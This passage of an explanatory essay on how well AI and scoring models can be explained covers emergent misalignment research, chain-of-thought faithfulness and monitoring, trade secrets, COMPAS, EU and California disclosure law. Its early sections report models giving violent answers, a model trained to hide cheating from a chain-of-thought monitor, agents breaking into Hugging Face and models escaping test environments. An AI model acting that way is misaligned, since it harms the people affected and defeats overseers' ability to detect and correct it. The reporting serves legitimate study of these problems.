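Betley, Warncke and colleagues found a stranger result by accident, which *Nature* published in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on examples of computer code with security flaws. As intended, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, whereas the original rarely did so. But it also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original, according to Nature Asia's summary of the study. When asked for philosophical reflections, it suggested that AI should enslave humanity, and it sometimes gave violent advice.

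The researchers called this emergent misalignment and found it in several other models. The finding is hard to reconcile with Salvaggio's rule of thumb that whatever is most common in the data is most common in the output, since the added data contained only code. In a control experiment, the person asking for insecure code gave a good reason, such as a computer security class. Models trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned, so the flawed code alone can't have caused the effect.

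This case is also better evidence about prediction than most, because the researchers asked experts what they expected before publishing. The experts found the result highly unexpected, according to a 2025 follow-up by Turner and colleagues, which rules out the possibility that the finding was obvious and only seemed surprising in later accounts.

The most popular explanation is that a language model learns to imitate all sorts of people from the text they wrote, including malicious ones. Training it to slip flaws into code without warning may strengthen its general representation of a malicious persona, which then affects its answers on every subject. In 2025, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to look for such a representation in GPT-4o. They found a feature that was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the model misbehave,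 and suppressing it reduced the misbehaviour. Training a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless answers was enough to repair it.

Other researchers compared a model's activity when it was told to be evil with its activity when it was told to be kind, and found that narrow training shifts models in the direction of that difference. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that such explanations depend on complicated manipulations of subjectively defined internal representations. That is a fair complaint about the label "evil", but the manipulations are harder to dismiss because they changed what the model did.

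The original model may also contain signs of what will go wrong. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded the activity that test questions produced in models before any narrow training, and could predict from it how well aligned the answers to each question would be afterwards. They also varied the training schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better in general, and found no strong example. If the first result holds up, developers could use it to predict problems before they fine-tune a model, even without knowing why the prediction works.

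Researchers still dispute why narrow data generalises so broadly, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) calls it an open question. The effect is robust. It appears even when researchers restrict training to a rank-1 adapter, which changes a matrix of weights only by the product of one column and one row. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, that means setting 2,000 numbers instead of a million. The measured rate of misalignment shifts substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. The usual measure also fails to separate misalignment from a general loss of ability, so a model that has only become worse at answering questions may look malicious. The paper's benchmark therefore compares each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one. The 20% is best read as a result for one model, one set of questions and one way of scoring.

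### What a chain of thought can tell a developer

Many language models now write a chain of thought before they answer, and developers can get information from it without analyzing the weights. Speaking about AI models in general, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that nobody understands a person's brain neuron by neuron, but we can ask the person to explain why they think something (quoted in Salvaggio). A chain of thought might serve as that kind of explanation.

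There is a good technical reason to take a model's chain of thought seriously. Each token becomes part of the next input, so the model can use the chain to store intermediate results. If a problem needs more steps than the network can carry out in one pass, some of those steps have to go through the text. For an easy problem, the model may not need the chain, and the text may have little to do with the answer. A fluent explanation can also be wrong, like the one Haiku gave after the fact for how it added 36 and 59.

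Researchers test whether a chain of thought is faithful, meaning that it reflects what led to the answer, by introducing an influence they control and checking whether the chain mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the correct option was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often, even when it was wrong, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

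In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the same idea to models trained to reason at length. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they could be fairly sure that the hint had caused the switch, and they checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%.

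Given these figures, a developer can't treat a chain with no sign of bad reasoning as proof that there was none. The figures probably understate how useful chains are on harder tasks, because a model can follow a hint without writing anything down but would have difficulty carrying out a long plan that way. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that a second model could catch a model cheating on programming tasks much more reliably if it read the chains as well as the actions. But when they penalised the first model in training for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it. A developer who uses the chain to correct a model therefore risks losing the chain as a source of information.

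Even an incomplete chain of thought can reveal a plan. Researchers call a model monitorable to the extent that an observer can detect misbehaviour from what it writes and does. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, investigators inferred the agents' motives from transcripts. In September, OpenAI stated that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is less monitorable, so developers can't count on monitorability improving as models do. Outsiders often have less evidence, since companies may hide the full chains from customers.

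### Expectations, and the surprises that get published

In a late 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. This meant that the system would correctly explain its internal process in a way people can understand, whether or not the choice was a good one. Only 20% of respondents thought this more likely than not.

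The survey is older than most of the research on circuits, and it records opinions about users, who usually see less than developers do. Some researchers are more optimistic about narrower goals. Anh Nguyen of Auburn University told Urbain in 2025 that by 2027 interpretability could reliably detect harmful intentions and biases in models. His view is compatible with that of the 80%, because a detector can flag a problem without explaining any particular answer.

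Published cases can't show how often developers predict their models correctly, because a company that expects an update to make its model slightly better at coding, and finds that it does, has little reason to write about it. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it published a long post-mortem only for the one that went badly wrong. A reader who knew only such cases would underestimate how much developers know.

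Selection can also work in the other direction, because companies don't have to publish their surprises. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, a piece for *Science*, Holz credits them for reporting this but points out that nobody outside the laboratories could have discovered or verified it. Outsiders also can't tell how many smaller surprises went unreported.

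The best evidence comes from cases where someone set the question in advance, such as the correct forecast of GPT-4's loss and the experts' mistaken expectations about insecure code. Amodei describes another such test, in which one team at Anthropic deliberately trained a fault into a model, for example a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams had to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Unlike OpenAI's testers with GPT-4o, however, these teams knew there was a fault to find.

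## Trade secrets and company disclosures

A company can understand its model perfectly and still hide how it works from the people being scored. FICO tells borrowers that payment history makes up about 35% of its standard credit score and the amounts they owe about 30%, but it doesn't publish the formula. The percentages describe borrowers in general, so a borrower who paid a bill late can't use them to work out how many points she lost, though FICO can. This is what Burrell called deliberate secrecy. Anthropic doesn't keep Haiku secret from its own researchers, but they still can't explain most of what it does.

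### Why companies prefer secrets to patents

Trade-secret law protects a formula like FICO's. Under the EU definition, reproduced in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), information is a trade secret if people in the field don't generally know it or have ready access to it, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. American law is similar. An owner doesn't have to register a trade secret, and protection lasts as long as the information stays secret.

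The law forbids misappropriation, which means getting or using a secret by improper means, such as theft or a breach of confidence. A rival may still discover the secret independently or work it out from a product it obtained lawfully. It may also hire people who know the secret, provided it doesn't get them to reveal it. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI after eight xAI employees moved to OpenAI at around the same time. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, a federal judge dismissed the case twice and held that asking a new hire about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft.

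Unlike a trade secret, a patent also stops people who arrive at the invention independently. In return, the owner must publish a description that would let a specialist reproduce the invention, and the protection ends after about 20 years. For a scoring formula, that description would reveal what the owner most wants to hide. American courts also refuse patents on mathematical formulas by themselves, and since a 2014 Supreme Court decision, running a formula on an ordinary computer has not been enough to make it patentable. Even with a patent, an owner would struggle to prove that a rival was using the model on private servers.

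A simple model is hard to keep secret if outsiders can query it freely, because they can easily reconstruct it. The loan score has four unknown numbers, so four exact answers are enough to find them. For example, someone could ask for the risk of an applicant with zeros for all three inputs, then raise each input to 1 in turn.

| Missed payments | Years in job | Debt ratio | Risk returned | Log-odds |
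|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 11.9% | −2.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 23.1% | −1.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 7.6% | −2.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 37.8% | −0.5 |

The first row gives the constant, −2. Subtracting it from the other rows gives the weights 0.8, −0.5 and 1.5. Lenders rarely let strangers do this, and most applicants get only a decision, which reveals much less than a probability.

Queries reveal far less about a language model. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) describes an attack that exploits a transformer's last step, which multiplies a list of numbers by a decoding matrix to score the whole vocabulary. If the list has 1,024 entries, the scores for any prompt are a combination of the same 1,024 basic patterns. By collecting enough outputs and counting the independent patterns, the researchers found the length of the list in two small OpenAI models. They also recovered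 the decoding matrix, apart from the choice of coordinates, for under $20. The attack revealed nothing about the weights in earlier layers.

### COMPAS and the people it scored

COMPAS rates American defendants and prisoners from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Its owner, Equivant, was called Northpointe until 2017. Officials fill in a questionnaire of up to 137 items from records and an interview, but Equivant stated in 2018 that the risk score uses only six inputs. Its score for violent reoffending is a weighted sum of a person's age, age at first arrest, and ratings for past violence, for work and education, and for failures to comply with court orders. The company has published this formula but not the weights. As far as outsiders can tell, COMPAS is not much more complicated than the loan score.

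The leading case on the use of secret risk-scoring formulas in sentencing is *State v. Loomis*. Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including fleeing from an officer. The scoring tool, COMPAS, rated him high risk, and the judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and couldn't check the accuracy of a secret formula.

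In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him. It reasoned that he could check the answers used to calculate the score, since most came from him or from public records, and that the trial judge would have passed the same sentence without it. But the court barred judges from using a COMPAS score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required reports that include a score to carry warnings, including one that the company does not disclose how it weighs the inputs. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The court had received few answers about it at the hearing and had turned down Northpointe's request to submit a brief.

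Checking the inputs did little to help Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York. In 2016, a parole board refused to release him, despite a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, after COMPAS gave him a high score. According to the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler, Rodríguez found that an official had mistakenly answered yes to a question on his form about notable disciplinary problems. He couldn't show how much the answer mattered because he didn't have the weights. The board released him in 2017. With the loan score, an applicant whose records wrongly show two missed payments instead of one can quickly calculate that correcting them would cut her risk from 27% to 14%.

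The Wisconsin court's reasoning seems weak on this point because a person who knows only the inputs can find an error but can't prove that it affected the result. A federal court in Texas took the problem more seriously in 2017, when teachers in Houston challenged a secret formula that the school district used to rate and dismiss them. The judge let their claim go ahead because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. He thought a public body might have to stop using the formula for such decisions, but not that the vendor had to reveal it. The district then settled.

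Outsiders can examine a secret model's results without its formula. Journalists at ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida, and looked up who was charged with a new crime in the next two years. Among those who were not, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Northpointe replied, correctly, that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Such an audit can measure a difference but is poorly suited to finding its cause. In 2020, Rudin and two colleagues disputed ProPublica's account of how COMPAS depends on age and race, and both sides had to infer the formula from its outputs.

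Other researchers used the Florida records to compare the secret formula with simpler methods. Dressel and Farid reported in 2018 that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, while a logistic regression using only age and the number of previous convictions was right about 67% of the time. Predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right 55% of the time. Angelino and colleagues (2017) reached about the same accuracy as COMPAS with three rules, which predict a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. For everyone else, the prediction is no arrest.

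These comparisons support Rudin's argument that a readable model need not be less accurate. They come from one county, and they can't show that COMPAS works the same way as either replacement. But they weaken the claim that courts had to accept secrecy to get better predictions.

### What a scored person in the EU may demand

A case about a phone contract led to a different rule in Europe. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her creditworthiness too low in an automated assessment.

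EU data-protection law entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Austria's data-protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK this information, and the company claimed a trade secret. It had told her little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court found this insufficient in 2019, but the authority responsible for enforcing the decision concluded that the company had done enough. CK went to court again, and an expert appointed by that court drew up a list of what she needed:

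- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her age, sex and address
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value she received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value, such as age bands

The expert also wanted the company to supply a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, calculated by the same rule, so that CK could check what it told her. With all this, CK would have known roughly as much as the loan officer knows about her scorecard.

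The Court of Justice, which interprets EU law, ruled in February 2025 that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it isn't a concise and intelligible explanation. One suitable method might be to tell the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result.

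This last suggestion is close to the flip question that Barceló and colleagues studied. For the loan applicant at 27%, the answer could be that one fewer missed payment would have put her under the lender's limit. She could check or dispute that answer, and it would reveal very little to a competitor. A company can therefore explain a decision without disclosing its model. Most people could do nothing with a page of weights, and someone who gets a good explanation may not need them.

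A company that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret must still give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much the person may see. In practice, unlike in *Loomis*, someone other than the owner gets to look at the model. The Court also rejected national rules, like Austria's, that generally exclude access when it would compromise a trade secret.

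The ruling is easiest to comply with when the model is a scorecard. If a deep network had made the decision, the company could still run it again with altered data and report what changed, but its own engineers might not be able to describe the procedure the network applied. The Court's method for handling trade secrets gives a judge access to what the company knows, so if the company has no such description, this method won't give the judge one either.

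### What developers of generative models withhold

OpenAI published less about each of its early language models than about the one before. It delayed the full release of GPT-2 for most of 2019 because of possible misuse, then published the weights. In 2020, it kept the weights of GPT-3 private but described the model's size and its mixture of training data. The GPT-4 report of March 2023 gave no details of the architecture, size, hardware, training computation, data or training method. It cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition mattered more at the time, though he expected safety to become more important.

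Many companies still keep back most of this information, along with their models' weights and, more recently, full chains of thought.

| Withheld | What outsiders can't do without it | Main reasons companies give |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model themselves or examine its internal activity | Copying, misuse |
| Training data | Check what the model may have memorised, and from whom | Investment, competition |
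| Architecture and size | Estimate cost, or compare designs | Competition, safety |
| Full chains of thought | Read how the model worked towards an answer | Copying, monitoring, ease of use |

OpenAI also withheld the chains of thought of o1, its first model trained to reason at length, when it released the model in September 2024. Users saw only a summary. OpenAI cited competitive advantage, user experience and monitoring. It wanted to check the chains for signs of manipulation, which works only if training hasn't taught the model to write chains that look acceptable. But without such training, the chains may contain things that a company doesn't want its customers to read, so OpenAI hid them.

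OpenAI's later experiments, in which a penalised model learned to keep its cheating out of its chains of thought, support the first half of this argument. The argument is a sound reason to hide the chains from customers, but not from independent evaluators, who could read them without affecting training.

Copying is also a real concern, because a rival can train its own model on another model's outputs, which researchers call distillation. A chain of thought provides much more to imitate than an answer. If a model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before a ten-token answer, hiding the reasoning removes more than 99% of the text a rival could train on. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it showed the model's full chains of thought. Later that month, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models for distillation. In May, Anthropic began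 summarising the longer chains of thought in its new Claude 4 models, which the previous version had shown in full.

### How much companies disclose

The most systematic measure of what companies disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. One indicator is whether the company discloses the size of its training data, and another is whether users can see intermediate tokens such as chains of thought.

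The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven submitted reports on their flagship models. For six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers compiled the reports from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two people independently scored every indicator and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores or supply more information, which raised the scores by almost ten points on average.

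| Area | Indicators | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data, computation and other resources used to build the model | 34 | 9.2 | 0 | 34 |
| The model itself and its release | 30 | 13.8 | 5 | 28 |
| How people use the model, and how the company oversees this | 36 | 17.8 | 7 | 33 |

The average total was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The companies whose models get the most attention scored in the middle or lower. Anthropic and OpenAI each got at most three of the 34 points for how they built their models, and Mistral and Midjourney got none. Naming the company that provided the computing power was the only indicator in that area that a large majority of companies satisfied.

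The Index's average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. These scores are good evidence that disclosure is poor, but not of how much it has declined. Some of the latest drop is real, as AI21 Labs gave figures for its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI, the university institute that publicised the results, highlights Meta's fall from 60 to 31. But only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same between the last two editions, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. In 2024, for example, a company could get a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but in 2025 it had to list the ones it had specifically trained the model for. The mix of companies also changed, and half as many submitted reports.

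A company that releases a model's weights may disclose little else about it. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all let people download the weights of the models that the Index assessed, yet they averaged only 30 points. Some of the indicators cover the model's design, but none measures whether the developers can explain an answer the model gives.

### Laws that require disclosure

The EU's AI Act has required companies to disclose information about new general-purpose models, including large language models, since August 2025. The regulator can demand technical documentation that covers the architecture, the number of weights, the training process and the data. Businesses that build products on a model get enough information to understand its abilities and limits. The public gets a summary of the training content, for which the European Commission has issued a template. Large companies must, for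 example, list the top 10% of internet domains they collected data from, by amount of content. The Act exempts developers of open models from some of these duties, but not from the public summary.

As in CK's case, a regulator may see information that the public may not, but must keep it confidential. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models score slightly higher on the Transparency Index, but Wan and colleagues attribute most of the difference to disclosures about matters such as usage policies rather than training data.

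Since January 2026, a California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI that is available to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. The summary must address twelve topics, according to Chambers and Partners' legal guide *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). These include where the data came from, roughly how many data points there are, and whether any are under copyright or contain personal information, but the law doesn't mention model weights.

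xAI sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. In its complaint, as the law firm Goodwin (2026) describes it, xAI claims as trade secrets the number of tokens it trains on, the types of data it has selected, and how the datasets serve the purpose of its models. It also claims any source more specific than the internet as a whole. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes its objection that the law "hands competitors a roadmap".

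xAI argues that the law is unconstitutional because forcing the company to reveal trade secrets takes its property without compensation, the law's wording is too vague to follow, and compulsory disclosure violates its freedom of speech. In early March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case proceeds. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry". PPC Land, a marketing news site, also describes the property claim as too abstract, since xAI had to show that the information it would have to publish qualified as trade secrets.

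This is hard to show for a summary. The Institute for Law & AI points out that companies can more easily claim secrecy for "nuts and bolts" details, such as the exact recipe for a food, because competitors can copy them directly. A statement that a model learned from web pages, books and computer code helps a competitor much less. The two sides might both be right about different documents, because the law doesn't specify how detailed a high-level summary has to be. A list of every dataset with its share of the total could well be valuable to competitors.

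xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The free-speech argument could have the widest effects. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, they depend on how demanding a test the court applies:

- **Strict scrutiny**, which xAI wants, would endanger nearly every disclosure law, including rules on AI safety in California, Illinois and New York.
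- **Intermediate scrutiny**, which the lower court applied, requires a valid public interest in the information. California argues that consumers need it to choose between products.
- **Rational-basis review**, which California prefers, would give states the most freedom to require disclosure.

The same appeals court had just let California require large companies to report their own emissions, in a 9 November 2026 ruling described in National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026). The court also found that two other requirements probably violate free speech. One covered emissions by suppliers and customers. The other covered climate-related financial risks, and reporting those requires predictions and subjective judgements. The number of tokens in a training set is a fact about a company's own product, so requiring companies to disclose it seems closer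 to the requirement the court allowed.

The judges who heard xAI's appeal on 18 November appeared sceptical of it, according to Atkins's *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (2026). They have not yet ruled, and the law remains in force. Anthropic and OpenAI are among the companies working to comply, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by CAIDP, a policy group that supports the law.

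### How much secrecy the reasons justify

Companies make three main arguments for secrecy, and each justifies less secrecy than they claim. One is that nobody will pay for good data if rivals can use the results for free. In its January motion, described in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026), xAI warned that enforcing the California law would "gut the AI industry". The investment argument is a serious one for detailed recipes and weights, which are very expensive to produce. It is weaker for broad descriptions, and IBM's score of 95 on the Index suggests that a company can disclose a great deal and still do business.

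The concern about copying is strongest for weights, since anyone who has the file has the model. Owners of scorecards also worry that people will game a formula they know. The risk depends on the input. If a borrower learns that missed payments lower her score and starts paying on time, the lender loses nothing. But if she learns that an old, unused account raises her score, she can keep one open without becoming more likely to repay. Gaming is less of a concern for COMPAS, because a defendant can't change his age or his past convictions.

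The risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold the weights of a model that could help someone attack a computer network or make a weapon. A developer can cut off a customer who abuses an online service, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded, and anyone who has them can train the model further until it stops refusing harmful requests. The risk of misuse hardly justifies withholding the sources of the training data, and it doesn't justify withholding a credit-scoring model at all.

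The main problem with secrecy is that outsiders have to trust claims they could otherwise check. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with the tests it uses to show what its model can do. Suppose a model answers 80% of a test's questions correctly, and half of the questions were in its training data. If it got all of those right from memory, it answered only 60% of the new ones correctly. The developer could compare its scores on the two halves, but a customer who sees only the 80% can't tell whether any of the questions were in the training data. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief from a free-speech centre at Columbia University, argues that disclosure laws can break up companies' monopolies on information and let people make informed choices.

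People also need information to contest a decision. Rodríguez needed to know one weight, and CK needed to know what had counted against her. Neither needed the company's source code or customer lists. The arguments for secrecy seem weakest in cases like theirs, where a simple model affects someone's liberty or access to services, because the owner can easily explain the result and the person has no other way to get an explanation.

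Confidential access is a possible compromise for large models. According to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it would give outside evaluators access to its internal systems comparable to that of its own risk teams. Such evaluators could check whether training data overlaps with tests, read full chains of thought and look for incidents that the company hadn't reported. The public would have to trust the evaluators, and the company can withdraw the access if no law requires it.

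### Four models, published and secret

Secrecy and complexity can occur separately or together, which gives four cases.

| | Published scorecard | Secret scorecard | Open-weight language model | Closed language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | The loan score | COMPAS | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4 |
| Who has the weights | Everyone | The owner | Everyone | The owner |
| Can the owner explain an output? | Yes | Yes | Only in part | Only in part |
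| Can an outsider explain it? | Yes | No | Only in part | Much less |
| What outsiders can study | The whole model | Its results, if they can get records | Its behaviour and its internal activity | Its behaviour, on the company's terms |
| What publishing the weights would add | Nothing | An explanation | Nothing | Material for research |

If Equivant published the weights for COMPAS, a prisoner or his lawyer could calculate how a mistake on his form had changed his risk score. A customer who had received a bad answer from GPT-4 could in principle repeat the much longer calculation behind it if OpenAI published the model's weights, but would have no better idea what the calculation meant.

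Publishing a model's weights would still help researchers. Cammarata could examine Qwen3-32B's neurons because Alibaba had released the weights, but outsiders can't record the activity of even one neuron in a closed model. The owner of an open model also can't hide its chain of thought from people who run it on their own computers, because the chain is part of the model's output. Researchers can test whether the chain is faithful, switch off parts of the network, or repeat an experiment that a company reported on its own model.

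Nobody can reconstruct how a model was trained from its weights alone. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the standard definition of open-source AI. A researcher who finds a strange feature in one of these models can measure what it does but may be unable to look up which training texts produced it. Some developers do publish everything. Mozilla mentions a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code of its national model. Anyone can search that model's training text for a suspicious phrase, or retrain the model without that phrase if they have enough computing power.
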